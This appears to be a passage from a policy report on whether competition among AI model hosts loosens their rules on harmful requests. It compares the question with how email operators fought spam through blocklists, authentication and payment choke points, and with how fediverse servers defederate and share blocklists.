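Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the clearest argument that competition can make firms safer. In his model, several firms use the same AI model and compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/n^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the effective amount of safety training data, b is how much safety failures cost the firm, and β is how quickly more data reduces them. A firm that trains for safety has fewer accidents and lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. This gives each firm an extra reason to invest, and competing firms generally invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. The company that supplies the model may invest too little, because the firms don't pay it the full value of its work.

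The result depends on b. If a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, so b is large. If a host helps a scammer, b may be close to zero, and then competition gives the host no reason to invest in safety. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful, which rules out wrong refusals, and he leaves out catastrophic risks. His argument therefore applies best to hosts whose business customers would notice and resent an unsafe answer.

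Contracts can also push hosts and resellers towards stricter rules. Kineto, an online service that uses outside AI providers, applies those providers' restrictions to its own users. A host that runs open weights on its own machines has no such provider, although a cloud company or data centre may impose rules of its own. A host with strict suppliers may still be able to offer other models under looser rules. 10a Labs found that Venice offered GPT, Claude and Gemini models alongside its permissive ones, so its suppliers' requirements, whatever they are, haven't stopped it from selling the permissive models.

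Insurers could also push hosts toward stricter rules by charging lax hosts more or refusing to cover them. It's unclear whether any do so yet, and insurers, like customers, would have trouble finding out how strict a host is. Insurance would also matter only to hosts with something to lose, which leaves out most hobbyists.

### What hosts' published rules show

If hosts had already finished a race to the bottom, their rules should look alike. Kahler, whose work Vogel and Kagan discuss, applied this test to countries and pointed out that tax havens would not exist after such a race, because every country would be equally lax.

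Hosts' published rules still differ widely. CloudSigma's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans phishing, malware and attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to give medical, legal or financial advice without proper qualifications. XAI Router's *Terms of Service and Content Review* bans pornography, violence and politics, and promises to help the police with suspected breaches of Chinese law. Venice advertises its access as unrestricted. Differences in local law and customers probably explain much of this variation, which is evidence that competition hasn't already pushed all hosts to equally loose rules. Some hosts could still be loosening their rules quickly while others leave theirs unchanged.

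Policies collected at a single point in time can't show whether hosts are loosening their rules, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of hosts' usage policies over time. Studies of other kinds of policy show that such a comparison would be feasible. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) collected 74 past versions of privacy policies from 11 companies and found 3,463 sentence-level edits between them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) used the Internet Archive and published change logs to follow 48 AI companies' rules for reporting security flaws. Some usage policies also carry dates that would help, such as xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, last modified on 23 December 2024.

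Even a complete archive would show only what hosts had promised. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compared how much notice providers promised before withdrawing a model with how much they gave. In both cases it could check, providers gave less than their policies stated. Mistral gave three months for one model instead of six. These promises weren't about harmful requests, but a host could just as easily stop enforcing a strict usage policy while leaving it on its website, so that, as with the American states, the text might not show the loosening.

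### A race or a niche?

Permissive hosting could spread through a race, in which existing hosts loosen their rules in response to laxer rivals, or through specialisation, in which new permissive hosts open for customers whom others refuse and existing hosts stay roughly as they were. The evidence so far fits specialisation better. Venice was never a strict host that loosened its rules under pressure, and it continued to sell mainstream models alongside its permissive ones. OpenRouter, an established company that chose to promote a permissive model, is only a partial exception, because a router can add a lax host without any other host changing its rules.

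Growth figures weakly support the same conclusion. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) reports that seven AI companies with roots in cryptocurrency, as Venice has, handled 7.5 times as much text in October as in January. OpenRouter's weekly volume had grown twentyfold by early September, to 137 trillion tokens. By these figures, the seven handled a little over 1% as much as OpenRouter. These companies are a rough proxy for permissive hosts, since many cryptocurrency companies aren't permissive and many permissive hosts have nothing to do with cryptocurrency. The figures give no sign that permissive hosts are taking over the market, which would frighten strict hosts into loosening their rules.

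Large hosts may also have good reasons to ignore small lax ones. In Vogel and Kagan's collection, Beth Simmons argues that powerful countries rarely drop rules that serve their own interests just because others don't copy them. A cloud company with hospitals and banks as customers could lose more by loosening its rules than it would gain from attracting Venice's users. However, someone who wants a single dangerous answer needs only one permissive host, whether that host is new or used to be strict.

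A fall in the average refusal rate doesn't show whether existing hosts loosened their rules or more permissive hosts opened. Suppose ten hosts each refuse 90% of harmful requests, and five new ones open that refuse 10%. The average across all hosts falls from 90% to about 63%, although no existing host has changed. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to send the same hosts the same harmful and harmless requests every month. A host that improves its filter will also refuse less, and without the harmless requests, researchers could mistake that improvement for a response to competition.

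Researchers could then apply to hosts the test that Konisky and Woods used on states. If strict hosts loosen their rules after their closest rivals do, but lax hosts don't tighten theirs when their rivals become stricter, competition is probably pushing hosts to loosen their rules. Researchers would also have to rule out other causes, such as a new model version that all the hosts adopted in the same month. They could check whether strict hosts were losing business because of their rules by looking at which customers left and where they went, but only hosts and routers have those records.

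## How did email operators deal with servers that let spam through?

If misuse of a host's model harms only people who aren't its customers, the host may lose no business over it, so competition alone is unlikely to make its rules stricter. Email had the same problem in the 1990s. Anyone could run a mail server, each operator chose its own rules, and those who let spam through rarely suffered for it. Other operators responded by refusing their mail. Later, the largest email companies, network providers and banks also applied pressure.

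### The open relay

An email usually passes through at least two servers. The sender's program hands the message to a nearby server, which finds the recipient's server and passes the message on. An open relay is a server that does this for anyone. According to Word to the Wise's *Open Relays and Mail Sinks* (2012), people once thought it polite to let their neighbours send mail this way.

Spammers discovered open relays in the mid-1990s. A spammer could send a relay one message with a long list of recipients, and the relay would deliver every copy. The relay's owner paid for some extra traffic, but the spam went to other people, and to their servers it appeared to come from the relay. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes lists of spam sources, recalls that the bulk mailer Cyberpromo changed relays constantly, which made them hard to block in advance. Some mail programs could be secured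 only with an unofficial patch, which administrators were reluctant to install.

Varian's model of reliability predicts this reluctance. An administrator who spent an afternoon closing a relay helped strangers but gained almost nothing and risked breaking the organisation's own email. Some owners didn't know they had a relay. In a mailing-list exchange that included Crosby, one administrator mentioned people who had found out only when another server rejected their mail with an explanation.

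### Looking up a server on a blocklist

That refusal probably came from a blocklist, a shared list of servers whose mail others are advised to reject. The Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS) started the first major one in 1997. Operators needed to check these lists quickly for every incoming message, so publishers put them in the domain name system, the internet directory that turns names like example.com into numerical addresses. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) documents this method, which was the usual one by then.

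Suppose a server with the address 192.0.2.99 wants to deliver a message:

1. It connects to the recipient's server, which sees its address.
2. The recipient's server reverses the four numbers and adds the name of a blocklist, which gives something like 99.2.0.192.blocklist.example.
3. It looks this name up in the directory, as if it were an ordinary website.
4. If the name doesn't exist, the address isn't on the list. If it is, the directory returns a code such as 127.0.0.2, and a further lookup may give the reason.
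5. The recipient's server refuses the message, asks the sender to try again later, or counts the listing as one sign of spam among several.

All this takes a fraction of a second and can happen before the server accepts any of the message's text. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. In October 2008, blocklists and other early checks stopped between 32% and 56% of its spam before it reached the filters that take more computing power.

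The publisher of a blocklist can't block email directly. Each operator decides which lists to consult and what to do with the result. But when thousands of operators consult the same list, the owner of a listed relay will soon hear from users whose email no longer arrives. The owner then has a reason to spend an afternoon closing the relay, because it now harms their own users as well as strangers.

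An anonymous history, *Open Mail Relay Abuse*, describes open relays as nearly extinct since 2005. Blocklists weren't the only cause, because by about 2000 the main mail programs came with relaying switched off, so an owner had to turn it on deliberately. Spam continued as spammers moved to botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. By the late 2000s, botnets sent an estimated 80% to 90% of all spam.

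### How the lists gained power and got sued

ORBS, a list run from New Zealand, tested other people's servers to see whether they were open relays, which forward mail from anyone. It tested even servers that had never sent spam. Many administrators resented this, and critics said ORBS also listed servers that weren't open relays. In 1999 a competitor started a list that tested a server only after receiving spam from it, published the evidence and removed any server on request. This list later became part of MAPS, while ORBS closed in 2001 under legal pressure from companies it had listed.

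MAPS was sued too. In 2000 the polling company Harris Interactive took it and several email providers that used its list to court, because Harris's surveys were no longer reaching many of the people who had signed up for them. MAPS thought that Harris hadn't properly confirmed that these people wanted the mail. Harris later dropped the case. Anyone can test whether a server relays mail for strangers, but people can disagree about how carefully a company must confirm consent. MAPS had in effect set a rule for the whole industry that most senders had never agreed to.

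The best-known case involved Spamhaus, which was then based in Britain. An American email marketing company, e360 Insight, sued it in Illinois for putting the company on a blocklist. Spamhaus stopped defending itself, and in 2006 the court ordered it to pay $11.7 million. In 2011 an appeals court cut the award to $3 because e360 had failed to prove its losses, so the ruling doesn't shield blocklist publishers from liability. Even with so small an award, a small volunteer-run list might not have survived five years of litigation.

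Operators eventually wrote down standards for running DNS-based lists. According to Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012), list publishers should make public their criteria for adding and removing entries and respond quickly to removal requests. Mail operators should avoid lists that charge for removal, because a publisher that charges profits from its own mistakes. Mail operators can enforce these standards by switching to another list.

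### Who sent this message?

A blocklist entry covers everyone who uses the same server, so one spammer can cause trouble for hundreds of innocent customers. It would be fairer to judge the organisation that sent the message, but the "From" line of an email is as easy to fake as the return address on an envelope. Three standards address this:

- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
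- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sender adds a digital signature to each message, which the recipient's server checks against a key that the domain has published.
- DMARC builds on both. A message passes if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner also publishes what should happen to messages that fail: nothing, the spam folder or rejection.

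None of these standards shows whether a message is wanted. A spammer can buy a domain for less than a dollar, set up all three and pass every check. But others can then hold that domain responsible for the spam. An email provider can count the complaints about each domain without blaming everyone who shares a server, and a bank can stop criminals from using its domain.

Adoption was slow while it was voluntary. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) examined 12 million domains and found that 56.5% used SPF, nearly two decades after its first official specification. Adoption was much faster when the US government required it. In 2017 the government told its civilian agencies to use DMARC and move to its strictest setting. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the share using DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months. But these agencies were a limited group that the government already controlled,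 and nobody could give the same order to the owners of 12 million domains.

### The rules for bulk senders

The largest email providers had almost that much power, since few companies can do without emailing Gmail users. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo introduced requirements for bulk senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, and a sender that does so once keeps that status permanently. Bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and let people unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click. They should also keep the share of messages reported as spam below 0.1%, and never let it reach 0.3%.

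Mail without proper authentication may be delayed, rejected or sent to the spam folder. A sender whose complaint rate exceeds 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven straight days. According to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*, Google first returned temporary errors for a small portion of the offending messages, which gave senders time to fix the problem, and planned to start rejecting mail in April 2024. Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025. Yahoo sets no exact threshold for bulk senders, but its Marcel Becker told the email company Mailgun that anyone who regularly sends mass mailings should consider themselves one. In May 2025 Microsoft began to require all three standards from domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com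 and Hotmail.

Google's figures suggest that senders responded quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. An earlier requirement for some form of authentication had already cut unauthenticated mail by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

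These are large changes, but the figures measure authentication, not spam, so a spammer who sets up DKIM counts as a success. The limit on complaints targets unwanted mail more directly, but Google's figures don't show how much difference it made.

### A few providers had most of the infected machines

Botnets were harder to deal with than relays because the infected computers belonged to millions of ordinary people. Some researchers thought internet providers should tackle botnets, but there were thousands of providers, and the worst might have been small, short-lived firms that no government could reach.

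Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (2010). They used a spam trap, a domain whose email addresses nobody had published or used, so anything sent there was almost certainly spam. Between 2005 and 2008 the trap received 63 billion messages from 138 million internet addresses. The researchers traced each internet address to a network and matched the networks to 200 well-known providers in 40 countries.

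Ten providers accounted for about 30% of the world's spam-sending addresses, and 50 accounted for more than half. The next 150 added only 8 percentage points. Address counts don't match the number of infected machines exactly, because one machine can change its address and several can share one, but the researchers found the same pattern when they used message volumes or daily averages. Computerworld reported that a later version of the study, with 109 billion messages up to 2009, gave similar results.

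Van Eeten's *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines* (Internet Governance Project, 2010) reports that a few dozen established internet providers could deal with a large part of the botnet problem. The problem had looked hopeless because any one of thousands of providers could be the weak link. The established providers also had room to improve, since similar providers could differ tenfold in their number of infected machines. One provider with over four million customers contacted about 1,000 of them a month about infections, though an infection rate of only 1% would have meant about 40,000 infected machines.

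Blocklists gave providers a reason to do more about spam, because customers whose mail bounced would phone for help, and answering those calls cost money. Some providers stopped customers' computers from sending mail directly to outside mail servers. In several cases, spam fell briefly but returned to its old level within about a month, because the infected machines had switched to the provider's own mail servers.

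### How long did the McColo shutdown work?

McColo was a small Californian company that rented out servers. Its customers included the operators of several botnets, and complaints to the company had achieved nothing. In November 2008 the *Washington Post* presented evidence about these customers to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both disconnected it on 11 November. Six major botnets lost contact with the computers that controlled them, and without new instructions the infected machines stopped sending spam.

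Spamhaus saw about 60% fewer attempts to deliver spam. Other organisations reported falls of between 5% and 90%, and Spamhaus suggests that the lowest figures came from people who counted only the spam that got past blocklists. Clayton's data support this explanation. At his British provider, the mail that blocklists caught fell by more than spam overall, so the spam that got past them fell by less.

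The drop in spam lasted about four months. According to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), spam was back at its old level by the second half of March 2009 and growing by an average of 1.2% a day. Google thought spammers might be building sturdier botnets and keeping each one's output low to avoid exposing another company like McColo.

Later shutdowns had even less effect. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered within a month when the provider 3FN went offline in 2009, and within two days when Real Host did. These shutdowns may have hit smaller operations, so the comparison isn't exact, but spammers had probably also learned not to depend on one company.

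### The banks behind the spam

Most spam exists to sell something, so researchers looked for the part of the business that spammers would find hardest to replace. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. They visited the sites and grouped those selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software into 45 sales programs. They then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised, and used the card records to see which bank received the money for each program.

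| What a spammer needs | How concentrated it was | How easily the spammer could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A domain name | One company registered almost 40% of advertised domains | About 900 other accredited registrars, under $1 per name in bulk |
| A web server | One company hosted just over 10% | Thousands of other companies, from about $30 a month |
| A bank that accepts card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of advertised goods | Few willing banks, and days or weeks of paperwork |

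Only 13 banks appeared in the purchases. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks could refuse card payments to banks on a "financial blacklist", which researchers could update with test purchases faster than spammers could open new accounts.

Card companies and brand owners soon tried something similar. According to Krebs on Security (2012), when a brand owner reports an illegal sale, Visa or MasterCard warns the seller's bank. The bank must then dispute the complaint, stop such sales, or pay escalating fines.

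*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), by many of the same researchers, followed 40 sales programs through two years of purchases. Bank accounts that received a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. Of the 48 accounts with complaints, 10% were replaced by another account at the same bank and 69% by one at a different bank. For the other 21%, no later order succeeded. Among 185 accounts that vanished without a complaint, orders stopped succeeding almost as often (18%), but 36% of the accounts were replaced by another at the same bank.

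So complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. Changing banks was still expensive, because a bank can keep part of a seller's income as security, sometimes more than $1 million. But the trade in pirated software collapsed, because one manufacturer complained about every program and pursued each new account as it appeared. A participant on an underground forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the sellers' term for such software. Stefan Savage, a member of the research team, reported in slides posted by Microsoft (2013) that 90% of the programs had closed. Medicine sellers had a larger and more profitable business, faced less thorough complaints and mostly survived.

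### Who paid for less spam?

Blocking also harmed people whose legitimate mail didn't arrive. There is no good overall figure for how often this happens, though administrators complain about it. In *OT*, a mailing-list post, Abbat (2020) answers a colleague who had found that blocklists "tended to block a lot of legitimate mail" and were often out of date. Abbat's own server gives listed senders a temporary refusal, which delays mail but loses less of it, because a genuine server will keep trying and can get through once the listing is gone.

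Small operators have less protection from such errors than large ones. If a blocklist entry would stop a great deal of wanted mail, Spamhaus may publish it for information only, which records the problem without blocking the address. This is a reasonable way to avoid harming millions of people, but a small company with the same problem is more likely to have its mail blocked. Some researchers worried that large internet providers would therefore become careless, because cutting them off would block too much wanted mail. But Van Eeten and colleagues found that large providers had, on average, slightly fewer spam-sending addresses per customer.

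Following the bulk-sender rules also takes expertise that small organisations may not have. If a charity sends its newsletter to 6,000 Gmail users in a single day, even once, Google permanently classifies it as a bulk sender. In Mailgun's survey, 36.9% of senders had never heard of the 2024 requirements, although many of them probably sent too little mail for the rules to matter.

Power over email has also become more concentrated. In the 1990s an operator who disliked a blocklist could choose another, and a sender refused by one server might still reach most people. Now a decision by Google affects everyone with a Gmail address, and a sender that breaks Google's rules can't ask it for help with delivery until the sender complies. Like a filter shared by every model host, this arrangement makes enforcement consistent but also spreads any mistake to everyone it covers.

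### Would the same methods work on model hosts?

Blocklists worked against servers that let spam through because a mail server is useless if other servers won't accept its mail. Model hosts don't depend on each other in this way, since each sends its answers straight to the person who asked. If every cautious host put a permissive one on a blocklist, the permissive host's users would notice no difference. Blocklists fit decentralised social networks better, because their servers do depend on each other.

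Harmful answers from a hosted model are also harder to detect than spam. Spam reaches people who didn't ask for it, and researchers can collect billions of examples with a spam trap, but a harmful answer goes only to someone who wanted it. Outsiders can send a host test requests, as Levchenko and colleagues made test purchases, but these show only how the host would answer, not how often people misuse it.

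Routers are the nearest equivalent to Gmail. A router could require hosts to disclose which model they run, test them regularly, send fewer requests to those that fail, and warn them before removing them. It could apply the strictest rules only to hosts that handle a lot of traffic. But Google pleases Gmail's users by blocking spam, whereas some of a router's customers want fewer refusals, and OpenRouter has promoted a model for refusing less. Hosts can also bypass a router by selling to customers directly, while a spammer can't reach Gmail inboxes without going through Gmail.

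Cloud companies resemble the internet providers in van Eeten's study, since a handful of them carry a large share of the exposed model servers that scans have found. A company's warning could help an owner who doesn't know that a machine is open to strangers, just as some people learned about their relay when their email was refused. It wouldn't persuade an owner who opened the machine on purpose to close it, and the company can't easily tell whether a customer's model is answering harmful requests.

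Networks could disconnect a permissive AI host, as they disconnected McColo. The host could then copy the same weights to a server elsewhere, perhaps within hours, because it would have no botnet to regain control of. Spam recovered in two days after Real Host was disconnected and in four months after McColo was, and the two-day figure may be the better guide to how quickly an AI host would return.

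Card companies might have more influence over permissive hosts that charge for access. But the card rules that worked against pirated software applied to sales that were illegal in the buyer's country, and selling access to a model that rarely refuses is usually legal. Hosts with roots in cryptocurrency may also depend less on cards than the pill sellers did.

Email authentication is a more limited precedent. Attestation of a host's model and settings would let a router or customer hold the right host responsible. But as with DKIM, a permissive host that was open about its settings could pass the check just as easily.

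Someone who runs a model on a home computer doesn't go through a router or cloud company, doesn't have to pay anyone, and doesn't need an internet connection once the weights are downloaded. The methods that worked on email could make large-scale fraud through commercial hosts more expensive, but they can't stop a person with their own copy from getting an answer.

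## What does blocking a badly run server achieve on decentralised social networks?

A model host can ignore other hosts that disapprove of it, but a social media server needs other servers to pass on its posts. The fediverse is a network of thousands of independently run social media servers that exchange posts through a common protocol, usually ActivityPub. Many run Mastodon, free software that works much like Twitter (now X), and others run a lighter program called Pleroma. Each server's administrator sets its rules, and no central authority can overrule them. An administrator who objects to another server can stop exchanging posts with it, which administrators call defederation.

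The best-known test came in July 2019, when Gab, a social network popular with the far right, joined the fediverse. Apple and Google had banned Gab's app from their stores, but switching to Mastodon's software let people reach the network through any existing Mastodon app. Mastodon's founder, Rochko (2019), explained in *Gab switches to Mastodon's code* that he couldn't stop this because he had given up any say over who used the software when he published it under a free licence. A developer who releases a model's weights gives up similar control. Rochko could still block Gab from mastodon.social, the server his project runs, and he did, leaving other administrators to decide for themselves.

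Many servers blocked Gab. Techdirt's *Gab, Mastodon And The Challenges Of Content Moderation* (2019) called the federated model "somewhat resilient so far". According to Rozenshtein's *Moderating the Fediverse*, more than 99% of Gab's users ended up interacting only with other Gab users, and Gab then cut its remaining links. The blocks kept Gab away from most of the fediverse, but they didn't shut it down or take away its software. The 99% figure also has no baseline, and many of Gab's users may never have wanted to talk to anyone else.

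### How a post travels between servers

Suppose Ana has an account on server A and wants to follow Ben, who has one on server B. Anaobi, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Will Admins Cope?*, describe how this works on Pleroma, and Mastodon uses the same protocol:

1. Ana tells her own server that she wants to follow Ben. She doesn't need an account on B.
2. Server A subscribes to Ben's posts on her behalf.
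3. When Ben posts something, B sends a copy to A.
4. A shows the copy to Ana. Other people on A can also come across it, in a timeline of everything that A has received from elsewhere.

If Ana breaks the rules, A's administrator can delete her posts or close her account. The administrator has no such power over Ben, and can only ask B's administrator to act or restrict what comes from B. Hachyderm's *Blocklists*, a page by one Mastodon server, lists three ways to restrict another server:

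- Rejecting media keeps out its images and videos.
- Limiting it lets Ana go on following Ben, but takes B's posts out of the general timeline, so people on A see them only if they look for them.
- Suspending it stops all exchange between the two servers. This is defederation.

One administrator can defederate alone, but the block works in both directions, so Ben also stops seeing Ana's posts. On Mastodon, it also deletes the follows between the two servers. Limiting is gentler and suits a server with a few troublemakers among many ordinary users, but it leaves more work for the administrator, who still has to deal with the troublemakers one at a time. Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Cities* (2025), which draws on a workshop with 18 experts, notes that volunteers have few tools for handling harmful posts in bulk and use defederation partly to save time. A few servers go further and exchange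 posts only with servers on an approved list.

### What happens to people on each side of a block?

Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, measured how defederation, in which one server blocks another, affected people who had been talking to users on the other server. They collected about 104 million public posts and 7,445 records of blocks, mostly from 2021 and 2022. They then selected accounts that had replied to someone on the other server in the 91 days before the block. They matched each one with an account that no block had affected and that was similar in how much it posted, how often it replied to people on other servers, how many servers it had contact with, and the size of its own server. After dropping accounts without a good match and blocks without a clear date, they had 214 blocks, with 258 accounts on blocked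 servers and 150 on blocking servers.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much the two groups changed:

effect = (affected accounts after − before) − (matched accounts after − before)

The change in matched accounts is subtracted because people often post less over time for reasons unrelated to a block. On blocked servers, the median affected account wrote 18.5 posts in the week before the block and 13 in the week after. The median matched account wrote 20.5 in both weeks, so the estimated effect, by this rough measure, was 5.5 fewer posts a week. On blocking servers, the median fell from 17 to 13 for affected accounts and from 15 to 13 for matched accounts, an estimated effect of 2 fewer posts a week.

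Colglazier and colleagues' main estimate comes from a statistical model that uses all 13 weeks on either side. For a typical account on a blocked server, the block by itself lowered posting from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6, a fall of 21.4%. Posting was also drifting down in general, and a matched account went down to 22.8. The table converts the model's estimates into percentages:

| | Effect on posting | 95% range | Effect on toxicity |
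|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts on blocked servers | −21% | −31% to −11% | None detected |
| Accounts on blocking servers | −8% | −22% to +7% | None detected |

The study found no clear sign that blocking reduces activity on the servers that do the blocking. But it included only 150 accounts from those servers, too few to rule out a fall as large as the one on blocked servers.

Colglazier and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google program that estimates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. People on blocked servers wrote less after the block, but what they wrote was about as toxic as before, whereas some communities have become more hostile after bans elsewhere.

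These figures don't measure how much abuse the blocking server's users received, which is probably what its administrator cares about most. A full block stops posts from the blocked server, but an abuser can still open an account on a third server, and the study didn't track whether anyone did. The study also had no access to private messages and couldn't show whether people who posted less had moved elsewhere. It excluded accounts that experienced blocks on more than one day, so it provides little evidence about cases like Gab, where many servers block the same one in a short time.

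Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues (2026) tracked 5,413 Mastodon servers over the year to July 2024 in *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion*. About 932 servers blocked others and 4,848 were blocked, with some in both groups. Nobody coordinated the blocks, but the overall pattern was stable. On an average day, 98.6% of pairs of servers kept the same relationship as the day before.

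In their simulation of how information would spread, information that started on servers that mostly received blocks did not easily reach the servers that issued them. Turning the blocks into open links made it spread further, but some separation remained because of who followed whom. This is weaker evidence than Colglazier and colleagues' data on real posts. Information in the simulation could cross between the groups only when enough of a server's neighbours already had it, and this assumption built in part of the barrier.

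### Who else gets cut off?

Blocking a whole server also cuts off users who did nothing wrong. *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web* (Hassan, Raman and colleagues, 2021) examined Pleroma servers that at least one other server had blocked. It used the Perspective tool to score their users' posts from 0 to 1 for toxicity, profanity and sexual content. Only 4.2% of the users averaged 0.8 or more on any of the three.

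That definition of a harmful user is strict. Someone who sends one threat among twenty friendly messages wouldn't meet it, and about one post in twelve on these servers counted as harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the share of harmful users rises to 13.6%. Perspective also scores only text, so it would miss a server that people had blocked for its pictures. Even so, most users on the blocked servers were probably not the reason for the blocks.

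Blocked servers held 86.2% of Pleroma's users, but this doesn't mean most users were isolated. Of all the servers that Pleroma administrators had blocked, 86.8% were blocked by fewer than ten servers. Users lose most when nearly every other server blocks theirs, or when they are on a small server that a very large one blocks.

The Carnegie Endowment describes how administrators may also block a server that was the target of a wave of spam because they mistake it for the source. Apart from Threads, Meta's social network, most servers have no appeals process, so a mistaken block can last a long time. A server that has fixed its problems may also stay cut off because nobody has time to look at it again.

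### How uneven are the rules?

Many administrators don't block other servers. Anaobi and colleagues collected the settings of 1,740 Pleroma servers between December 2020 and October 2021, and found that 66.9% ran only the software's default policies. These do things like hide old posts or mark certain hashtags as sensitive, and none blocks a particular server. Only 28.8% of servers had switched on the main tool for acting against other servers, although its use affected 85.4% of all users.

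Relying on the defaults can be reasonable, since someone who runs a server for six friends may have no reason to change them. But Anaobi and colleagues found signs that administrators were short of time. Most servers (71.6%) had only one administrator, and the number of posts grew by 60.3% during the study while the number of administrators grew by 35.6%.

Servers first acted against another server an average of 82.3 days after first contact with it. The average was 19 days for Gab and 98.4 days for a less famous but also controversial server. These figures overstate how slowly administrators respond to abuse, because they count from first contact and the other server may have behaved well for weeks after that. The difference between the two servers suggests that a bad reputation gets a server blocked sooner.

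Server administrators seem to largely agree on what to forbid but differ more in how much they enforce their rules. *Federating Governance* (Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong, 2026) classified 28,910 rules from 6,660 Mastodon servers. Harassment, hate speech and illegal content were the main subjects on servers of every size, though larger servers had longer rules that were harder to read. The sample included only servers that had published at least one rule, and the comparison with enforcement is limited because the Pleroma study covered different software.

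### How a shared blocklist decides whom to include

An administrator with little time can start from someone else's blocklist. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published the list of servers they blocked, and only 169 of those gave reasons, most commonly spam, followed by harassment. Of the servers with 1,000 or more users, 45.3% published their lists, compared with 13.9% of those with 10 to 24 users.

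People who combine many servers' blocking decisions into one list have to decide how much agreement to require. The Seirdy Tier-0 list includes a server if at least 15 of 27 chosen sources block it. CARIAD, from the non-profit IFTAS, requires 51% of its sources to agree and adds a human review. FediNuke includes only the worst servers on Tier-0.

A threshold like this resembles the majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues suggested as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, since one administrator with a grudge can't put a server on the list. If each of the 27 sources had an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking a given harmless server, the chance that 15 or more would block it would be less than one in 100 million. But the threshold also leaves some bad servers off the list. If each source has a 50% chance of having blocked a new spam server, the list will include that server only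 about 35% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the sources decide independently, but shared lists encourage administrators to copy each other. If 15 of the 27 had imported their blocks from the same older list, a single mistake on that list would be enough. Outsiders can't check for this because Tier-0's compiler doesn't name the 27 sources. Garden Fence, another popular list, also relies partly on sources that aren't public. The compilers may have good reason for secrecy, since people who ran email blocklists were sued, but it makes their thresholds hard to trust.

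Another complaint is bias. Zhang and colleagues report that Garden Fence's compilers acknowledge a bias towards English-language sources, and CARIAD's acknowledge one towards the views of richer Western countries. A threshold can't correct a bias that most of the sources share. *Fediverse Blocklists* points to three problems with lists in general: they don't include their selection criteria, an entry is either on the list or off it, and they can keep growing. Administrators also share warnings under the hashtag #fediblock, but according to the Carnegie Endowment, people sometimes use it for personal disputes, and harassers use it to discredit their critics.

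Large servers are hard to punish, whatever the lists contain. Two of the moderators Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to block mastodon.social because they thought it was poorly moderated, but a block would have cut their own users off from a huge number of people. More than 800 servers promised in advance to block Threads. Threads had 300 million users in late 2024 and the rest of the fediverse had about 14 million, so losing all 800 servers would have little effect on Threads.

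### The case for letting each server decide

Rozenshtein defends local moderation despite these weaknesses. He argues that large platforms want a huge and varied group of users, one set of rules for all of them, and few angry users, but can't have all three at once. The fediverse gives up the single set of rules. He calls the result "content-moderation subsidiarity", after the political principle that the smallest body able to make a decision should make it. Users who dislike their server's rules can move to another, which gives administrators more reason to listen to them.

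Moving to another server is harder than this suggests. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) disputes the common claim that users can easily take their data, posts and followers with them, and cites Mastodon's own documentation. Rozenshtein himself notes that Mastodon users can move their followers to a new account but not their old posts, so people who have been on a server longest lose the most by leaving. The new server might also block servers that some of their friends use.

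Rozenshtein's argument is strongest for speech on which people reasonably disagree, such as politics. One server can allow it and another can refuse to carry it, so people can speak without forcing others to listen. He treats spam and images of child abuse separately, because hardly anyone defends them. Controlling these depends on whether small servers have the means to find and remove them. He is cautiously optimistic, because servers could use the same automatic scanning as the big platforms and governments could act against the worst servers. He also thinks the cost of this work might push people towards fewer, larger servers, as happened with email.

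### IFTAS and the cost of a shared service

IFTAS (Independent Federated Trust and Safety) tried to provide that scanning for small servers. It used hash matching, which recognises copies of images that investigators already know about. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Child protection organisations keep databases of the hashes of known abuse images, so a service can check new files against them without holding the images.

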